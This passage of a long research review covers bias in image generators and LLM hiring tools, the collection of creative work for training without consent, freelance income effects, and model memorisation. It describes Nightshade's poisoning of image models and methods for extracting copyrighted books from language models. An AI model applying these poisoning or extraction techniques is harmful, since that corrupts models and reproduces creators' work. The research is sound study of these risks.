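The paper also includes a small comparison with GPT-image-1, an OpenAI model, using a single prompt and 20 images for each of five occupations. About 70% of its images showed men, against 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion versions. (The paper gives 68.5%, which is impossible with 100 images, and its table adds up to 70.) Men made up 80% of the OpenAI model's programmers, compared with 97% to 100% for the other models, but all of its construction workers were men. With 20 images per job, the margin of error is around 20 points, so this is only weak evidence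 that the OpenAI model is less skewed. The comparison did not cover OpenAI's newer image model, GPT-Image-2.

### Did the model add anything to its data?

The strongest challenge to claims of amplification came from Seshadri and colleagues, who could search the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.4 directly. For each of 62 occupations they sampled 500 training images with the occupation in the caption. They then generated 500 images from each of four short prompts and compared how far each set was from an equal split:

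$$A = |\,\text{women in output} - 50\,| - |\,\text{women in training data} - 50\,|$$

By this measure the model seemed to amplify the bias in its data by 12.57 points. But the comparison was uneven. Nearly 60% of the captions contained explicit information about gender and the prompts contained none. Many captions also described clothing or surroundings, and some used the word in another sense. "President" in a caption could mean the head of a company, while the model took it to mean a head of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore made the two sides more alike, one step at a time:

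| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the model's amplification, because many of those captions specified gender. For captions without gender words it was 2.05 points, which is still small. So most of the apparent amplification came from differences between the short prompts and the training captions. Seshadri and colleagues give engineers as an example. Women appear in 25% of the training pictures of engineers, but in only 10% of those whose captions don't mention gender. When the prompt doesn't mention gender either, women also appear in 10% of the pictures the model generates.

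This is convincing as an account of what the model learned, at least for an early version of Stable Diffusion, but it doesn't refute a gap measured against the workforce. In the figures that Gupta and Brown use, women are 16% of engineers, so a model that depicts only 10% of engineers as women underrepresents them even if that share matches its training captions. Matching the prompts to the captions also leaves out the prompts that matter in practice, because hardly any users write prompts like web captions. Seshadri and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they say the two baselines are used to answer fundamentally different questions.

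If the model mostly reproduces its training captions, a developer can try to fix the captions. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting them to resemble the prompts people type.

### Do models only mirror society?

A common defence of skewed output is that the model just shows the world as it is, and two studies partly support this. Luccioni and colleagues found that the output of all three systems was correlated with US labour statistics. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that reward models tend to give men higher scores in male-dominated jobs and women higher scores in female-dominated jobs.

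The best recent evidence against bias amplification comes from Germany. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, tested five models, including DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6.1 and SD 3 Medium, with English and German prompts for 151 occupations. They analysed 21,140 images and found no increase in gender bias relative to German employment figures. In technical jobs, four of the five models overrepresented women relative to the workforce.

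However, Klassert and colleagues compared broad sectors rather than single jobs, so too many men in one job can cancel out too many women in another, as with the brewers and tailors. They also had to match the 151 occupations to the official sectors as best they could. One set of German prompts used feminine job titles, which in effect specify a woman, and including those pictures would raise the women's share. The models were much less balanced on race. The share of white faces from SD 3 Medium rose from 68% with English prompts to 97% with German ones.

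*BiasIG* (2026) also reports that newer models are fairly balanced by sex but not by race. It tested eight models, including SDXL, which did worst of the four in Gupta and Brown's test. The two studies used different prompts and scores, and small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect the results. Seshadri and colleagues found that "a portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly images of men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly images of women. It would therefore be wrong to say that every recent image model exaggerates gender imbalances in the workforce.

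The defence that image models only reflect society often fails for particular jobs. Teaching, for example, is mostly female, but the generated images made it 83% male. Bianchi and colleagues found a similar mismatch for race. In the US figures, cooks are more likely than chefs to be white, but Stable Diffusion drew most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white, following the prestige of the jobs rather than the people who do them.

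Gupta and Brown's results are also hard to explain if image models simply reflect society. They compared four model versions with the same workforce, in which women hold about half the jobs when the 20 occupations are weighted equally. Women made up 19% of the people in SDXL's images and 30% of those in SD 3 Medium's. Because the workforce was the same, this difference must come from the models or from how the researchers ran them.

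## Effects of biased output on hiring and belief

An image model that draws almost every pilot as a man may cause representational harm, which means depicting a group unfairly or leaving it out. Allocative harm occurs when a biased system deprives someone of a job, a loan or a service. The image audits measured only how models depict people. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) point out in *Can AI Judge You?* that AI audits often report which groups a model associates with which jobs without showing any effect on decisions.

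Most hiring experiments have a model judge fictitious applicants who differ only in a name or a similar cue. Differences in its judgments show how the model would treat real applicants if an employer relied on it, but they do not show that anyone has missed out on a job.

### Names on résumés

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. They put names typical of Black or white men or women on 554 résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions, and selected the 10% that matched each description most closely. They then tested whether the selection favoured one group for each model in each of nine occupations, making 27 tests.

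The models significantly favoured white names over Black names in 85% of the tests, and men's names over women's in 52%. They favoured white men's names over Black men's in all 27 tests. The 85% is a share of tests, so it doesn't measure how many applicants would lose out.

Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about five and a half times as common in web text as the Black men's names, to reflect the US population. When they used equally common names, the result reversed, and the models favoured Black names in 52% of tests and white names in 22%. The first comparison is closer to what an employer would encounter, but the second suggests that the models may have been responding partly to how common a name was. The models ranked documents rather than writing answers, so the results may not apply to chatbots.

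### African American English

Deleting names doesn't remove every sign of an applicant's background. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English or standardised American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, they measured how likely each model was to associate the writer with particular adjectives, jobs and verdicts.

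The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of these speakers and 62.1% of the others. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for the others.

GPT-4 produced adjectives such as "intelligent" and "brilliant" when asked directly about African Americans, but its top adjectives for speakers of African American English included "suspicious" and "aggressive". Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. GPT-3.5 made more positive open statements about African Americans, but its associations with the dialect were not clearly better. A test that names the group can therefore miss a prejudice that appears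 when the model has to infer the group from dialect.

This is strong evidence of representational harm in models up to GPT-4. The evidence of allocative harm is weaker, because courts don't decide cases from a single social media post and few people write résumés in dialect. Screening software that reads applicants' posts could still encounter dialect, though.

### Age and gender in ChatGPT's résumés

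For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, to write 34,560 résumés in June 2024. The résumés were for people with male or female names in 54 occupations. On average, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them 0.92 years less experience. In US census data, working men and women do not clearly differ in age.

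ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women, so older men scored highest. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. The extra benefit of age for men was small. The regression coefficient is 0.04, apparently in points per year, which would mean about one point over 25 years.

The invented ages are a representational harm, which a real applicant could correct by entering the right dates. The scores are closer to an allocative harm, but the older applicants' résumés probably listed more experience, and preferring experience isn't necessarily bias.

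### Tests of newer models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created pairs of applicants with identical education and work histories, gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one, and asked the model whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for real job advertisements. A similar test compared men with women. These are four of the results, in percentage points:

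| Model | White minus Black invitation rate | Male minus female invitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, behaved much like the human employers in the field experiment that Gao and colleagues copied, who favoured white names by 1.6 points. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap by race or gender.

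Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias, but they did not test this, and a single model is weak evidence about a generation. Many of the newer models were also small, cheap versions. Still, the old pattern has also weakened or reversed in other tests. In November 2026, Roy and colleagues reported little or no name-based bias in four models, including for Indian surnames associated with caste. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation by Rozado, in which nearly all of 22 models favored women across 70 professions.

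Gao and colleagues point out that a screening tool that favours Black applicants or women also fails to treat people equally. A white man rejected because of that bias would suffer an equally real allocative harm.

### Why the direction changes

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate a salary for each résumé instead of deciding whether to offer an interview. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had each model act as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 1% to 2.8%.

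One of the five was a DeepSeek model, and the DeepSeek model in Gao and colleagues' test favoured women for interviews. The two tests may have used different versions, but the same model could select more women for interviews and still suggest lower pay for them, so an audit of only one of these decisions would miss the bias in the other.

Much of the gap came from the wording of the descriptions. Keita and colleagues gave the male versions adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions adjectives such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in these ways. When they used identical wording for both versions of 300 résumés, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Masculine wording raised it in all eight cases.

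Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. The models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

Some of what looks like bias comes from the format of the test. Roy and colleagues found that the order of two résumés significantly changed which one a model chose. If an audit always put the same group first, this effect would look like a preference between groups. Comparing only named applicants can also hide the effect of including a name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models rated résumés with names below an otherwise identical nameless one, while others rated them above it. If a model marks down every named résumé equally, the groups look equal even though applicants who leave their names off have an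 advantage.

An employer therefore can't assume that a published result applies to its own system. It would need to test the model it uses with its own prompt and kind of decision.

### Does human review help?

Many employers have a person review the model's recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 528 people recruited online. Participants saw a job description and five résumés: two from qualified white men, two from equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one from an unqualified man. They had four minutes to choose three applicants to interview. Anyone who rejected the unqualified man therefore had to choose two applicants from one group and one from the other.

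For high-status jobs, participants without AI advice chose a white majority 49% of the time. That share rose to 75% when the simulated AI moderately favoured white applicants, at rates based on the behaviour of real embedding models. It was 90% when the AI recommended only white applicants and 9% when the AI recommended no white applicants. Even participants who called the advice poor moved towards it in some conditions.

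Participants probably followed the advice more readily than they would in a real hiring decision. The qualified applicants were about equally good, so participants lost little by following it, and none of them would have to work with the person they chose. But bias is also hardest for a reviewer to notice when applicants are similar. The experiment is good evidence that human review does not reliably remove bias, though it doesn't show how often biased advice changes real decisions.

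### How bias passes from AI to people

People can follow a recommendation without changing their own views. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, examined whether exposure to biased AI also changes the judgements people make for themselves. Their feedback loop works as follows:

1. People produce slightly biased data. Fifty participants judged whether groups of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy on average. "Sad" was correct half the time, but they chose it 53% of the time.
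2. A model trained on these judgements exaggerates the bias. An image classifier chose "sad" for 65% of new groups.
3. Other people learn the bias from the model. Another fifty participants gave their own answer for each group of faces before seeing the classifier's. Their share of "sad" answers rose from 50% beforehand to 56% on average, and to 61% by the last round.
4. Those people's judgements become training data for a later model, and the process repeats.

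The second step depends on how noisy the data are. A model can learn to classify the faces if the labels are mostly accurate, but if they are inconsistent, it does better by choosing the more common label. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the classifier on labels with the same three-point bias towards "sad". Its bias stayed at three points when the labels were otherwise accurate, but it classified every face as "sad" when they were otherwise random.

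People who saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's did not become significantly more biased. The classifier had more effect partly because its bias was stronger and partly because it was labelled as an AI, since participants learned less from the same classifier when they thought it was a person. In a separate task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people's own judgements more accurate.

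Glickman and Sharot also tested a generative model, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed sets of the generated pictures, each set for 1.5 seconds, and made the choices again. The share choosing a white man rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes is about 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 13.

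That is a sizeable shift from such brief exposure, but it concerns one occupation, and Glickman and Sharot say nobody yet knows whether it lasts. Some participants may also have guessed the purpose of the pictures. Guilbeault and colleagues found a related effect with ordinary image search. People who had found a picture of a woman for an occupation estimated the average age of its workers as 5.5 years lower than did people who had found a picture of a man. However, the participants chose the pictures themselves, so their existing beliefs could explain part of the gap.

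Outside the laboratory, researchers have documented the first two steps best. Web captions used for training contain gender imbalances, and released image models reproduce them or, in some comparisons, exaggerate them. The evidence for the third step comes from experiments, one of which used pictures from a real product. Glickman and Sharot did not test the fourth step. It is plausible because developers collect training data from the web, where generated pictures circulate, but a complete loop remains a prediction.

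### From audits to injured people

Few cases trace a named person's loss to a generative model's bias, partly because the measured gaps are small. In Gao and colleagues' test of 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name, GPT-3.5 Turbo invited only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The bias is obvious across that many pairs, but a rejected Black applicant has no matching applicant for comparison and could not tell whether the name had made the difference. The applicant may not even know that the employer used a model. Incident databases are also unlikely to capture such small, scattered disadvantages.

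According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells AI screening software to employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't establish that the software discriminated, and screening software doesn't necessarily contain a generative model.

Another 2026 lawsuit concerns the use of applicants' data rather than bias. In January, the job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software assesses applicants for large employers. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that the company secretly collected sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants and scored them from 0 to 5. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the case had a federal docket number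 by late April.

The plaintiffs rely on consumer-reporting laws, which also cover credit reports, and say that Eightfold did not give applicants proper notice or a chance to correct errors. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) notes that they do not claim the algorithm was biased. Their case also does not depend on whether a generative model produced the scores, which is unclear from the published summaries. A win for the plaintiffs would therefore not show that generative AI had discriminated against anyone. It could make discrimination easier to investigate, though, because applicants could see their scores and compare them with other people's.

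## Creative work used for training without consent

Many writers and artists complain that AI developers trained models on their books and pictures without asking. The job applicants suing Eightfold make a similar complaint, that the company collected their data without telling them.

Some creators want consent, meaning that they agree before anyone uses their work. Others mainly want credit or payment, and a creator can get one of these without the others. A publisher might license a novel to a developer and share the fee with a novelist who would have refused the deal. An illustrator might let anyone train on her drawings for free as long as they name her.

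### An illustration's path into LAION-5B

Suppose an illustrator posts a drawing of a fox on her website in 2019. She adds alt text, a short description that screen-reading software reads aloud to blind visitors. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, saves the page's code. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe what LAION, a German non-profit, did with billions of such pages:

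1. Software searched the archive for images with alt text and stored each image's web address.
2. Roughly 300 rented computers downloaded the images. The software dropped very small files and descriptions of fewer than five characters.
3. CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits a picture, compared each image with its alt text, which now served as a caption. LAION discarded about 90% of the 50 billion images because the match was poor.
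4. LAION published the remaining 5.85 billion pairs as a list of links and captions, without the images.
5. Developers downloaded the images from the links and trained on them. The makers of Stable Diffusion used several subsets, including one of pictures that software had rated as attractive.

Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended that people use the dataset only for academic research. Stable Diffusion nevertheless became a commercial product.

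The illustrator could have opted out of crawling, but in 2019 she had little reason to. LAION had the address of every image, and its software estimated whether each one carried a watermark, which often means that somebody claims rights in it. LAION published that estimate as a label and let users decide whether to use the image. Nobody could have contacted the makers of all 5.85 billion images, and the alt text often doesn't name them. But a developer could have started with collections whose owners had already asked contributors for permission.

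### A book's path through a pirate library

Books usually reached developers through pirated copies. In 2020 the programmer Shawn Presser released Books3, a set of about 196,000 books copied from a pirate site. The research group EleutherAI included it in the Pile, a public collection of training text. Library Genesis is a much larger pirate library.

Judge William Alsup's June 2025 order in Bartz v. Anthropic describes in unusual detail how Anthropic obtained books and used them for training. Anthropic downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis that June. It then chose books for training and copied them again. Software removed repeated text such as page headers and turned the rest into tokens. Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It did not ask the authors'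 permission for either the downloaded or the purchased books, and authors earn nothing from second-hand sales.

Developers could have asked permission much more easily for books than for web images, because a book names its author and publisher, and publishers employ people to sell rights. The obvious time to ask was when developers chose where to get their copies. Many authors did not learn that their work was in Books3 until 2023, when the journalist Alex Reisner published a searchable list of its titles in the Atlantic.

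### Does training wrong the maker?

A campaigner quoted in Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes "creators pushed into competition with systems built on their own intellectual property". Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer copied the work.
2. The maker did not agree.
3. The resulting product competes with the maker.
4. So the developer wronged the maker.

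Copying starts before training does. Anthropic had complete books on its servers before any model learned from them, and LAION's computers downloaded every picture just to check its caption. Defenders of AI training often reject the first premise on the grounds that learning is not copying, just as a student who reads a thousand novels and then writes one hasn't copied any of them. That argument only addresses what happens during training. Because of the earlier copying, the first premise is true even if the finished model retains nothing of the works.

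People who post drawings publicly implicitly agree to some uses, such as visitors looking at them and search engines indexing them. Defenders dispute the second premise by arguing that this agreement also covers training. But it is hard to believe that in 2019 the illustrator agreed to let her drawings train image generators that hardly anyone had heard of, or that she wrote a description for blind visitors so that a company could use it as a caption. The defence also fails for pirated books, because their authors never posted them.

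The third premise is only that the product competes with the maker, which can be true whoever owns the style. One objection is that nobody owns a style. On this view, copyright protects particular works, and artists have always learned by imitating each other, so a generator that draws in a familiar style takes nothing that belonged to anyone. This objection applies better to the conclusion, because lawful competition can ruin someone without wronging them.

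New tools have displaced creative workers before. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, points out that photography reduced demand for portrait painters and that musicians once feared the phonograph. Creators can answer that an image generator needs pictures that people made, whereas a camera doesn't need paintings. This difference is real, but it isn't enough to show that training without consent is wrong, because a novelist is also free to study every bestseller in a genre in order to outsell their authors. The creators' argument also needs a premise about when it is wrong to use people's work to compete with them.

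The argument that developers used creative work without consent is much stronger for books taken from Library Genesis, which had no right to offer them, than for pictures on an open website. Whether US law excuses the copying as fair use is a separate question.

Payment would not fully answer the complaint either, because creators would still have had no chance to refuse. The payments could also be small. If developers divided $1 billion equally among the image-text pairs in LAION-5B, the payment would be about 17 cents per pair, and an illustrator with 300 pictures in the set would get about $51.

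### Freelance work before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence on income comes from online freelance platforms, where clients buy small jobs and can switch to AI quickly. To control for trends that affect the whole platform, economists compare the change in work exposed to AI, such as writing, with the change over the same months in work that AI affected less.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) covers about 80,000 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, writers and editors got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative to freelancers in less exposed occupations. Designers and artists had nearly the same losses after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. The average freelancer earned only about $200 a month on the platform, so a 5.2%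 loss is roughly $10 a month. A strong record did not protect freelancers, and the best ones may have lost more. The data includes only profiles still active in April 2023, so it leaves out people who had already given up and probably understates the losses.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) instead counted job posts, 1.39 million of them, on a platform they do not name. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, writing posts had fallen 30% relative to data entry, audio and video work. After the image generators came out, graphic design posts fell 18% and 3D modelling posts 16%. These declines are much larger than Hui and colleagues' 2%, partly because they measure posts rather than jobs, and as few as a quarter of posts led to a hire. The journal version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* adds that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid.

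The result for writing looks more solid than the one for images. The 2024 draft gives each type of work as a share of all posts:

| | Before | After | Change relative to comparison jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 10.0% | 7.9% | −29% |
| Comparison jobs, around ChatGPT's release | 12.4% | 13.6% | |
| Graphic design and 3D modelling | 27.6% | 30.2% | −1% |
| Comparison jobs, around the image generators' release | 12.2% | 13.5% | |

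In these simple totals, image work barely declined. The published estimates use weekly counts for each country and job type and apparently weight small and large markets equally, so declines in many small countries could produce the 17% average decline for image work. Findings on image work also differ between studies. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) notes that a 2023 study of Upwork found a drop in demand for text and coding work but none for image work.

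More recent data show that the decline in writing work continued. Over two years, content-writing postings on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as postings overall, according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026). According to Mediabistro's summary of *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of business spending, more than half of the firms that paid for work on freelance platforms in 2022 had stopped by 2025, and the platforms' share of company spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%. These figures include programming and other work, and some firms may have hired the same people directly.

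Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, argues that losses have been greatest in translation, basic copywriting and simple logo design, while freelancers who sell judgement along with the product have often gained. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports that 21 of 30 Bangladeshi freelancers used generative AI in their work, and that 13 of those 21 said it was replacing human work.

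### National statistics and surveys

Official statistics look much less alarming. *Creative work in the age of generative AI* (Makridis, 2026) compared US artistic occupations that language models could affect a lot with those they could affect less, and found no clear fall in earnings. In census data through 2024, artists in the more exposed occupations earned slightly more in 2023, but this advantage then faded. Their hours rose more clearly, so their hourly pay may have fallen.

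The exposure scores come from an index for text models, which gives composers 0.70 and dancers 0.04. The index could therefore understate the exposure of an illustrator who competes with image generators. Averages for whole occupations would also hide a fall in one kind of commission.

Surveys of creators report the largest losses. The Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, asked 549 illustrators in 2026, and 46% said they had lost work because a client used generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. According to *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a report on the survey in the Chinese newspaper 新京报, over half of those who could estimate the loss put it at £2,500 or more in a year, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. Some 36% said clients had asked them to trace, alter or redraw an AI image. The association warned against blaming AI for all the losses, since creative budgets had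 been shrinking for years.

Photographers' answers are harder to interpret. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that 58% of respondents to the Association of Photographers' 2026 survey said they had lost commissions to AI, the same share as in 2025, but the average reported loss rose from about £14,400 to £34,900. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that respondents' incomes still rose by 10%. A few very large losses could have raised the average, and only a fifth of the members replied.

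For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 artists, most of whom they verified as professionals. Of the respondents, 54% said AI had reduced their income and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. But 99% disliked generative AI, and the researchers acknowledge that people with strong negative views were probably more likely to take part. In Clementine Collett's 2025 survey for the University of Cambridge, 39% of 258 British novelists also said generative AI had already reduced their income.

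I would trust the surveys more on what illustrators are asked to do, such as redrawing AI images, than on how much money they have lost, because respondents often have to guess why a client stopped calling.

### Would consent have saved the income?

All these studies measure what happened when AI became available, but none compares it with a world in which developers had trained only on work whose makers agreed. Creators would have faced competition in that world too. Adobe says it trained the first version of its image generator Firefly on licensed stock pictures and material out of copyright, yet an illustrator loses the same income whether a client replaces her with Firefly or with Stable Diffusion.

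Some losses come from the lack of consent. The creator loses a fee she could have charged, and she may lose sales to a model that imitates her in particular. If too few creators had agreed to let their work be used, the models might also have arrived later or been worse, which would have delayed their competition with creators. Nobody knows how large that effect would have been.

Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, provides good evidence on competition between AI and human artists. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found that after a prominent image generator launched, illustrators who did not mainly use AI posted less and their pictures received fewer bookmarks. Comic artists, who must keep characters consistent from panel to panel, were less affected. Illustrators cut back most if they drew characters popular with AI users, such as Pokémon.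 The harm followed the increase in competing pictures, and many of the illustrators did not themselves hold rights to the characters.

### Hollie Mengert and the Sky voice

In 2022 a Reddit user adapted Stable Diffusion to imitate the American illustrator Hollie Mengert, using 32 of her pictures, and released the model for anyone to use. Mengert told the writer Andy Baio that she couldn't have given permission even if the user had asked, because clients such as Disney owned some of the pictures. Under copyright law, the request to use Disney's pictures would have gone to Disney. But the model carried Mengert's name and imitated her style, which Disney didn't own and copyright doesn't protect. A law that required consent from rights holders could leave someone in her position without a say.

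OpenAI seems to have had consent for the recordings behind ChatGPT's "Sky" voice, but many listeners thought the voice was Scarlett Johansson's. Johansson said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked her in September 2023 to voice the product and that she declined. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated the voice, and Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson plays an AI. OpenAI paused the voice within days. It said Sky was another actress using her natural speaking voice, and the Washington Post found that the company had hired that actress months before it approached Johansson.

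If that is right, the actress agreed and was paid, and the complaint came from someone whose recordings may not have been used. Copyright covers a recording but not the sound of a voice. The closest American precedent is Midler v. Ford, a 1988 appeal ruling for the singer Bette Midler after Ford's advertising agency hired a soundalike to imitate her. Her claim depended on deliberate imitation of a widely known voice. Altman's post makes deliberate imitation plausible in Sky's case, but the hiring dates count against it. A little-known audiobook narrator would have trouble bringing such a claim.

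### Blocks, cloaks and poison

Website owners can list unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that within about a year such restrictions had spread to around 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training set, and 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Crawlers can ignore the file, though, and many artists post on sites whose settings they don't control. The file also doesn't cover copies of an image on other sites. LAION-5B contained an estimated 700 million duplicate images, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), so an illustrator who blocks crawlers from her own site may still have her work collected from a fan's blog.

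Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, slightly alters a picture's pixels so that a model processes it as if it were in a different style, while a person sees almost no change. A model trained on the altered pictures should then produce a poor imitation of the artist's style. Artists had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023, according to *Glaze* (2023). The paper also reports that the tool can't protect work already in circulation and won't remain effective forever.

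*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) had people compare imitations of artists made from pictures protected with Glaze with imitations made from unprotected ones. If Glaze did nothing, people would prefer each about half the time. With ordinary training, they preferred the imitation from protected pictures 30% of the time, so Glaze helped somewhat. When the researchers first added noise to the protected pictures and cleaned them up with an upscaling model, the median rose to 40%. Picking the best of four methods made the protection useless for most of the artists.

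Nightshade, from the same Chicago group, is meant to damage models trained on the pictures it alters. These pictures teach a model to confuse, say, dogs with cats, and in the group's tests fewer than 100 of them could corrupt a single concept in a version of Stable Diffusion. The group wants to make training on unlicensed pictures risky enough that developers prefer to pay for licensed ones. In 2025 other researchers presented LightShed, which detected Nightshade's changes in 99.98% of cases and could largely remove them. An artist can't update a picture that someone has already downloaded, so whoever holds the copy can wait for a better removal tool.

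Rules set by platforms and buyers may work better against competition from AI work. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) found that about 4% fewer new human artists joined Pixiv in early 2023 than a year before, and that the number recovered after the site tightened its rules on AI pictures. Some of the artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey sell at conventions that ban AI work, and some record themselves drawing in case a customer accuses them of using AI. Others have gone to court, and Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new AI copyright suits that month.

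The surest way for photographers to keep their work out of training data is not to publish it online. PetaPixel reports that the number of photographs publicly visible on the websites of Association of Photographers members has fallen by 46%, which the association attributes mostly to fear of scraping. But clients also use those websites to find photographers to hire.

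## What models retain of the works they were trained on

Taking a photograph off the web does not change models already trained on it. Those models may retain a close copy of the photograph or almost nothing of it. A model has memorised training material if it retains the material closely enough that someone could reproduce it. Researchers usually test for memorisation by extraction, which means deliberately prompting a model to produce a particular training text or image. When a model produces training material without anyone trying to extract it, Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, call it regurgitation.

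An exact copy has the same words in the same order, while a near copy differs slightly. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) got Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to produce a near copy of the first Harry Potter book, with "Mom" where their British edition has "Mum".

A model's output can resemble a work without being a near copy of it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and a pale shape among the trees, but no passage matched the book closely enough to count as extraction. Copyright covers near copies and can cover borrowed characters and plots. A model can also imitate an artist's style, as one did with Hollie Mengert's, without reproducing any particular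 picture.

### Why models retain repeated works best

Each time a model trains on a passage, its parameters shift to make each token slightly more probable given the tokens before it. A single appearance has a small effect, which later training on other text can weaken. When a passage appears on thousands of web pages, the effects add up until the exact wording is far more probable than any alternative.

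The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested, which came from four companies, all retained the same two passages of Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved*. Those passages contain quotations found all over the internet. Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, could still complete parts of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, but only where Coates quotes widely copied texts such as the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

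Image models also retain some of the images they were trained on. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training data and recovered roughly 100 of the images. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of the field, puts the study's total at over a thousand, but *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes 1,280 of the images to small models trained on CIFAR-10, a research collection of tiny pictures.

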